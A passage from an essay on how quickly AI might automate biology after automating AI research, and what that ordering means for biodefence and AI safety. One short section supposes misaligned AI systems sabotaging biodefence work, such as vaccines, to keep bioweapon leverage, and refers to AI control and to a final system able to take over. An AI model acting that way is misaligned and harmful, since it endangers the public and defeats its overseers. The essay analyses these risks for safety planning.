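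Much laboratory work still fits Reed's description. A paper may say that a biologist grew her cells for three weeks, but it probably won't explain how she noticed on day nine that they looked unhealthy. Biologists also publish fewer of their failures than their successes, so a model trained only on published papers would underestimate how often experiments go wrong.

Developers can usually get some data in biology by paying for experiments, and learning more from each experiment can save a lot of time. Suppose an AI system needs a million trials to learn some laboratory skill. The robots that GPT-5 used at Ginkgo tested about 200 mixtures a day, and at that rate a million trials would take almost 14 years. If automated AI researchers made learning a thousand times more efficient, the system would need 1,000 trials, which would take five days.

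Nobody knows whether an improvement that large is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some reason for optimism, since by one rough measure, current language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. But this measures only computation, and a system could need much less computation to train without needing fewer experiments. More efficient learning also can't make any single experiment faster.

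**Simulation.** Hayek's point mostly doesn't apply to cells. A tumour cell's response to a drug doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a laboratory can measure it without customers. Reed's other objection does apply, because a biologist can find the errors in a simulated cell only by comparing it with real cells.

In most of biology, the closest equivalent to deploying AI throughout the economy is letting it run experiments. Reed accepts in a footnote that AI companies could collect data by recreating parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and paying people to wear cameras at work, but he thinks this would also take a long time and a lot of money. That is a good objection for an industry with thousands of kinds of workplace, but building a laboratory is a much smaller task. Anthropic has already built one, and OpenAI has used Ginkgo's.

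His argument works better for medicine than for laboratory biology. Patients decide whether to keep taking a drug that makes them feel sick, and regulators help decide which risks are acceptable. A company would still have to learn much of this from real patients.

Reed's argument supports the claim that an AI biologist can't get far ahead of the experiments it learns from, but it doesn't show the stronger claim that AI must spread through the economy before it can automate biology. How long biology lagged behind AI research would then depend on how many experiments developers could run and how long each one took.

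### Feedback that includes a laboratory

Ord's mathematics helps to show why the length of the experiments matters so much. He calls the time it takes one AI system to produce a better one the generation time. If T₁ is the length of the first generation, T₂ the length of the next and so on, then the time to go through n generations is

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … + Tₙ

Ord proves that a model of an intelligence explosion can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are. The generation time therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite. He doesn't expect any real system to reach infinity, but the same sum shows how a small fixed delay can come to take up most of the time in a process that is otherwise speeding up.

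If the first generation of AI takes a year to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take just under two years, and a thousand wouldn't take more than two. If each new AI biologist also has to learn from three months of new cell experiments, ten generations take about four and a half years, and every further generation adds at least three months.

The length of training runs sets a similar minimum for AI researchers, but they can reduce it much further. Progress in biology could still be extremely fast if each generation were much better than the last. An AI biologist might also need new experiments only occasionally, in which case most generations would avoid the delay.

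### Automating the work of teaching new skills

Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train open language models, agrees with Reed that models gain most new skills only when developers work on them. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to AI 2027, he writes that "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident." He expects reinforcement learning in entirely new fields to progress slowly, as it has in robotics. The tasks there require different kinds of action, and real equipment changes as it wears, so a model has to keep learning just to maintain its performance.

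But preparing a model for a new field is part of AI research, so if AI automates all of AI research, it will automate this too. A commenter who defends AI 2027 similarly replies to Lambert that the scenario is about AI systems that beat people at the whole job, including the messy work with data. If 1,000 AI engineers each matched Mechanize's pace of one environment a week, they could build 52,000 in a year, and there could be millions of such engineers.

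I think this is the best reply to the objection that developers add skills one at a time, because a slow method can become fast when labour is almost free.

Having AI engineers make tasks works well for the analysis of biological data, because they could use the huge number of datasets that biologists have already published. It works less well for laboratory work, because even a million engineers can't determine the correct answer to a task if nobody has done the relevant experiment.

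### Evidence that skills carry over

General training has improved AI in many fields at once before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares GPT-2, which mostly wrote grammatical nonsense, with GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with at least 100,000 times as much computing power, after adjusting for better algorithms, and didn't have to build a separate system for each subject. But GPT-4's training data covered all of these subjects, so its success shows that one method can work for many fields when there is plenty of text about them, not that practice in one field improves performance in another.

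Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may have made models better at science. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, guessing gives a score of 25% and experts score about 70%. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, but about 18 months later the best reasoning models had passed the experts' score. Developers had trained these models largely on problems that a computer can check, so the improvement in science looks like carry-over from that training.

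Another explanation, from Lambert in Interconnects, is that developers treat popular tests, including GPQA, as training goals. He says they can't honestly train on the test questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for new ones that look practically identical. If so, models may have improved at science questions partly because they practised them. Even without this problem, GPQA tests only written answers, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can plan a year of experiments.

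Lambert also reports a clearer case of carry-over from his own work on the model Tülu 3. A small set of artificial examples that taught the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doesn't think researchers could have reached it by steadily improving a score. In biology, PertMind got better at predicting how genes respond in cell types it hadn't seen in training, but the carry-over stayed within one narrow kind of task.

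Reed thinks AI companies would have published better evidence that reinforcement learning generalises if they had it. He notes that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly pressed Amodei on the question, Amodei kept drawing a comparison with how earlier models generalised from text. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning fails to generalise, since companies have reasons to keep their best training results secret. A commenter on Reed's essay adds that models sometimes start to generalise suddenly after long training, so generalisation that is slow today might speed up.

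A developer could test this more directly by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on code and mathematics, then having both predict the results of biology experiments finished after the models' training data ended. If the copy with extra training did better, its skills would have carried over. The developer could also count how many new results each copy needed to reach the same accuracy. If the copy with extra training needed 1,000 and the other needed 10,000, the training would have cut the number of results needed to learn biology by a factor of ten. The argument for fast carry-over requires this kind of improvement in learning.

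### Robots

To automate all of biology, AI would also need machines that can do the physical work. Aschenbrenner used to think robotics would hold AI back, but now sees robotics mainly as a problem of algorithms, which automated AI researchers could solve. In Situational Awareness, he estimates that it would take a few years at most to solve this problem, test robots in the real world and make enough of them to build their own factories.

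*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies control and cost as the main barriers. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The hardware can do much better, since surgical robots under human control can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane inside. Costs could fall as production grows. Solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper as global capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, which is a drop of about 27% with each doubling. If robots followed the same pattern, a $100,000 robot would cost $10,000 after total production had grown about 150-fold. Laboratories could probably afford expensive robots if each replaced several technicians, so control matters more than cost for biology.

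Ajeya Cotra expects AI to automate other sciences quickly once it is good enough at intellectual work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that by the early 2030s AI will probably be better than any human expert at everything people can do remotely, including the remote parts of virology. It could then direct people to build robots for it. She thinks that within a year or two AI could control enough machines to make more of itself, which would include gathering raw materials, running chip factories and repairing the equipment.

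Factories repeat the same tasks far more often than laboratories do, so robots that can make chips might still be unable to do many of a biologist's rarer procedures. But repairing all the equipment in a chip factory takes varied manual skill. Carroll predicts that most laboratory tasks will have to wait for machines that can do work like plumbing and car repair, and he might consider robots that could do all these repairs close to that.

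Even then, the robots might not be everywhere. Kokotajlo said in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that if people kept AI under control, most people's lives in 2030 might be largely the same, with hyper-efficient robot factories in special economic zones nearby. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, has AI automating most of the economy by about 2029. AI systems might run thousands of experiments inside the zones for years before a biologist working outside them saw any robots.

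### How long the lag might last

The estimates below start and end at different points, so they can't be averaged, though with some care they can be added together. If AI beat experts at all intellectual work 1.25 years after automating coding, as Lifland expects, and took control of physical production one or two years after that, as Cotra expects, the whole sequence would take about two to three years.

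That total is probably too short even if both of them are right. Their estimates are medians, and a delay can turn out much longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. With several delays in a row, there are more chances for at least one to be very long, so the median for the total is usually longer than the sum of the separate medians. Lifland mentions a related effect in his own forecasts. His median dates for automated coding and for AI that beats top experts are three years apart, although his median estimate of the gap is 1.25 years.

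| Who | Kind of lag | How long | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | Skill, from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI | Probably a year or less, at most a few years | Automated AI researchers can quickly fix any missing skills |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | Skill at physical work | A few years at most | Robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms |
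| Kokotajlo and Lifland in 2025 | Skill, from AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to superintelligence | About two months, with an 80% range from four days to over 100 years | Many AI research skills transfer to other fields |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Skill, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at practically all intellectual work | 1.25 years | AI keeps speeding up AI research |
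| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | Skill, from AI that beats experts at remote work to AI that controls physical production | A year or a couple of years | People build the first robots under AI's direction |
| Reed | Skill outside coding and AI research | No figure, but not soon after AI automates AI research | Models need practice data that only real use can provide |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Skill in fields unlike those in the training data | No figure, but slow, like progress in robotics | Developers have to work on each new field |
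| Paleka | Effort, from automated AI research to automation of other work | A year or two | Developers put their best people on AI research first |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Results, averaged over all fields | A century of progress within a decade of AI matching human research effort | Slow experiments raise the research effort needed only about tenfold |
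| Amodei | Results in biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | Better choices of experiment make up for much of the waiting |

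## What the order of automation means for biodefence and AI safety

Even a lag of a year or two between automating AI research and automating biology could matter a great deal if AI improved very quickly during those years. Ajeya Cotra explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She thinks that once AI has automated AI research, much depends on how good it is at everything else, because people will want its help protecting themselves from the next generations of AI.

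### Cotra's redirection plan

Cotra imagines the world learning that AI companies have automated all or almost all of their AI research. Progress that would have taken 10 to 30 years might then take two years, or even six months. The first systems in this period might not be very dangerous, but the last could be able to take over the world. Before AI reaches that point, she wants to move as much AI labour as possible from AI research to protective work.

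Some of that labour would go to alignment, so that each generation of AI systems helps make the next one safe. AI systems could also find and patch security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploited them. Others could work on biodefence by detecting new pathogens, developing treatments and helping manufacture protective equipment. Cotra would also use AI to improve collective decisions, for example by searching for policies that opposing groups could all accept.

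She knows it sounds reckless to rely on AI to solve a problem that AI causes. But she points out that cars made drive-by shootings possible, and police responded partly by using cars. Unlike with AI, though, society had decades to adjust to cars.

Cotra's plan is compatible with slowing down. By default, almost 100% of AI labour would go into making better AI, and in a full pause 0% would. Redirection means any share in between. Cotra would prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years instead of one, with AI doing protective work throughout. But her plan needs a window of at least several months, because there would be no time to redirect AI labour if AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days.

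### The unlucky case

The plan would also fail if AI systems were extremely good at AI research and bad at everything else. In Cotra's example, the systems can do little except help their successors learn from less data. They search for better training methods almost blindly, with no more understanding of the world than AlphaFold has, until one method produces a superintelligence with very general abilities. People might see this coming for six months or a year and still have no AI that could help them prepare.

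Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such narrow systems wouldn't be very troubling, since they couldn't take over or invent weapons. That is true of the narrow systems, but the danger in her example comes from the last system they build.

The extreme version of this case now looks fairly unlikely. Cotra noted that much of alignment research resembles other machine-learning research, and that AI was already speeding up her friends' alignment work. AI agents have since found ways to reduce ten well-understood alignment failures, and other AI systems have proposed drugs that work on cells in a dish. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and recommends preparing for AI that can do nearly all of their intellectual work.

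A milder version is still plausible. Cotra expects AI to be worse at tasks that are less like programming and machine learning, and she worries especially about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. She also expects it to be better at writing plans than at carrying them out, because feedback on a year-long project is slow. Such a system might design an excellent face mask but help little with manufacturing a billion of them.

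Cotra proposes having the automated AI researchers work on the missing skills. If AI were poor at biodefence, a company could direct these researchers to build a model that was good at it before building one that was even better at AI research. She thinks it might be worth making AI somewhat more capable for this purpose, as long as people could still control it.

This should work well where a skill is missing only because no engineer has worked on it. Biodefence may also lack experimental data. Suppose a company has 12 months, and training a good AI biologist takes 13 successive rounds of two-week cell experiments. The experiments would take six months, and the AI biologist could start work only after that. If a laboratory had collected the data in advance, the company could use the AI biologist for almost the whole year. In moral philosophy, people may not agree on what a good answer looks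 like, and more AI researchers wouldn't necessarily change that.

### What redirection would cost a company

A company would fall behind its rivals if it were the only one to redirect its AI labour away from AI research. If its speed of progress is proportional to the labour it puts into that research, the delay is the share diverted multiplied by the length of time it is diverted. Diverting half of the labour for a year would leave the company six months behind where it would have been.

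Cotra thinks the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other when the window opens. A company with a one-month lead could then divert about 8% of its AI labour for a year before it lost the lead. If it diverted half, it would lose the lead after two months and finish the year five months behind. If each year brought ten years' progress at today's speed, those five months would equal about four years of progress at today's speed. The company would lose much less ground if a shortage of computing power for experiments had already left some of its AI labour with little useful AI research to do.

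Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't redirect much of their AI labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do more of their safety work as it improves, but she said they didn't specify in their plans what fraction of their AI labour they would use for this. She guessed that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 of them on safety. By the same arithmetic, that would slow its progress by about nine hours a year, so competition alone wouldn't be a good reason to do so little.

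If every leading company diverted half its labour, none would lose its position. Wiblin suggested the companies sign a contract to do this, but Cotra expected it to conflict with antitrust law. A government could require it, but inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Cotra doubts that regulators have enough technical expertise to decide this. She would like companies to report the share and raise it gradually, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes.

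**Taking computing power from customers.** A company could also free up computing power for safety work by serving its customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking the computing power from AI research. In the model, taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so the company wouldn't fall behind in the way described above. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving extra computing power from customers to safety early on lowers it to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut AI research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

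These percentages show how the model behaves and aren't forecasts. Gan assumes that a company starts with 50% of its computing power on AI research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and he also has to assume how much each extra unit of safety research helps. Doubling the safety share would take about a ninth of the customers' computing power. That could cost a company a lot of revenue, but competitors couldn't use the freed computing power to overtake it.

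**AI that people can't trust.** The AI systems doing the protective work might be misaligned. Wiblin thought this would mostly be a problem for alignment research. Cotra disagreed, because an AI system that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would also have a reason to do biodefence badly. People could check all its work, which would take up much of the time available, or rely on unchecked work and risk handing it power. She is fairly optimistic about AI control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it does useful work even if it is misaligned. A sabotaged vaccine would probably fail in trials, but the trials would take months that people might not have.

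**Buying AI labour from outside.** Foundations and governments could pay for protective work even if the AI companies didn't want to do it themselves. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that it might one day spend billions of dollars on AI labour for this work. It could protect itself against rising prices by owning chips or shares in companies that make them, but it would still need access to the best models. She expects companies to be selling that access when the window opens, because they will be competing closely, but she is much less sure that they will later.

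### Pledges since the calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but that claim is too vague for an outsider to check.

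Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a plan in which Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, outsiders would find it harder to buy AI labour for defence.

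Later that month, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *AISN #83*, cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee. Evaluators and auditors could help reveal how a company uses its AI labour, but neither the accord nor Amodei's three steps specify how much of that labour should go to protective work.

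Some pledges do contain numbers. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund, and may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Shareholders still have to approve the plan. The fund could buy AI labour for biodefence, but the only focus The National reports is AI's effect on jobs. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund, is closer to what Cotra wants, but its budget is fixed, so it wouldn't automatically grow as AI labour became more plentiful.

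In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. A pledge of computing power is therefore not much use unless someone can enforce it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and voluntary actions by Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of these principles is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This would create more time for protective work, but someone would still have to assign AI labour to that work.

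*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (which also wrote *AI 2027*), has the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan says the group also proposes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research whose results are open to others. These minimums are the kind of number Cotra found missing, but they are only recommendations.

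### Why biological defence may lag behind attack

Chan and colleagues think the order in which AI speeds things up will matter more for biology than for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly on computers, so AI could speed up both about equally, although organisations may be slow to install patches.

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

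Suppose that cases of a new disease double every week. If AI cut the time needed to design a vaccine by four weeks, production could begin with one-sixteenth as many cases. That would be very valuable, but factories that can fill 50 million doses a week would still need 160 weeks, or about three years, to fill one dose for each of the world's 8 billion people.

The mismatch would be worse if AI companies released models with strong biological skills before they had good safeguards against misuse. It could also be worse if AI became good at research long before it became good at physical work, because vaccine production depends on factories.

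### Defences that need an early start

If AI labour arrives only a year before the danger, it can't do much for a defence that takes two years to build. Suppose a country wants a reusable respirator for each of its 50 million essential workers, and its factories can make 2 million a month. The stockpile would take 25 months, so if the country expected only 12 months' warning, it would have to start at least 13 months before the warning came. AI might help it expand the factories, but builders and equipment suppliers would also need time.

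Ajeya Cotra recommends that people specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at later. She gives stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment as a prime example. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she also suggested that some generalists working on AI risk should move to biosecurity. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, relying largely on a colleague for the second figure. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and offered plenty of straightforward work, such as detecting pathogens, storing protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise things. One commenter replied that there was little evidence for an existential risk from biology. Even if that is right, the equipment would still be useful in a smaller pandemic.

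In January 2026, the research organisation RAND and the group Helena brought together 22 people from AI companies, biotechnology, biosecurity and universities to discuss biological threats. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* summarises the results. For a pandemic, the participants favoured good protective equipment and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These defences work against many airborne pathogens, so people can start building them before they know which pathogen will cause the next pandemic.

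| Defence | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Finding flaws and writing fixes | Getting organisations to install them |
| Vaccines | Design and analysis of trials | Trials, manufacturing and giving people doses |
| Pathogen detection | Recognising unusual DNA in samples | Installing equipment and collecting samples |
| Respirators | Design and planning of production | Building factories and filling warehouses |
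| Cleaner indoor air | Design of filters and lamps | Fitting them in millions of buildings |

Many of these projects need money more than new science. The workshop participants repeatedly raised the need for sustained funding and political support, which almost none of their proposals has. A government could fund these projects now without waiting to find out when AI will automate biology.

### Reasons for more optimism

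AI could still help defenders a great deal. In the example where cases double every week, detecting the disease two weeks earlier would mean a quarter as many cases. AI can also do some defensive work at the speed of software, such as checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The workshop participants suggested that AI companies could share information about suspicious users.

Defenders also greatly outnumber attackers. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* suggests that giving scientists AI assistants could therefore help defence more than attack. But the defenders' greater numbers may not matter much, because a single successful attack could start a pandemic. People who work on biological risks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This cult killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

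Attackers also need physical skill and equipment. The AI models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices with laboratory work, though newer models might. If SecureBio is right that experts' unwritten knowledge matters less than people think, attackers' inexperience may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

A lag in biology could help. If AI becomes good at AI research first, it won't yet be much use to someone who wants to design a pathogen. Alignment researchers could use the interval to make AI systems more trustworthy before those systems become expert biologists. Chan and colleagues also note that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in narrow fields long before it did so in general. But the interval might be short, and it would help only if companies used AI for alignment research during it.

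### Bringing defensive and medical biology forward

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a three-part series in May 2026 on how to shape AI for biology. According to the summary in *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, she expects AI to compress decades of biological research into years. But she doesn't expect cures to arrive automatically, and warns that the same systems could make it easier to turn pathogens into weapons. She therefore wants policies that speed up medicine and strengthen defences at the same time.

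The second part describes "autonomous biological discovery", in which AI systems automate every step of research and manage the whole cycle. Such systems could explore biology that evolution never reached. Evolution usually can't reach a better design if the steps towards it make an organism worse at reproducing, but a designer can skip those steps. This could help researchers develop new medicines, but it could also make new pathogens more dangerous.

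In the third part, Pannu uses smallpox to show how much work can remain after the science is done. Edward Jenner demonstrated a vaccine in 1796, but the campaign that eradicated the disease began only in 1967 and took about ten years. She concludes that coordination and political will were the main obstacles. The example somewhat favours her argument because the vaccine already existed, whereas nobody yet has a cure for Alzheimer's disease to distribute. But it is still a good reason to fund delivery as well as AI discovery.

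Governments could steer companies towards this work by paying for results. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. A promise to buy 100 million doses of a new vaccine would give a company a reason to use AI labour to develop it and to build a factory, even if AI research were otherwise more profitable.

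Speeding up biology has its own risks, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development.

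Wiblin raised a related concern that a company hoping to develop treatments might train a model that is very good at altering viruses before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to plan countermeasures. Cotra's remedy for the unlucky case could create this problem if a company tried to fill the gap in biodefence by training a model on everything known about dangerous pathogens.

Companies can reduce this risk by controlling who uses such models and what the models learn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu proposes "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would restrict the most dangerous biological data and leave most other data open. Vaccine researchers may need some of the restricted data, and the checks required to get it could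 slow their work.

The risk also depends on which parts of biology people speed up. A model that designs viruses to deliver gene therapy could also help someone design a harmful virus. A cheaper air filter is almost no use to an attacker, and a building manager can install it long before AI automates biology.
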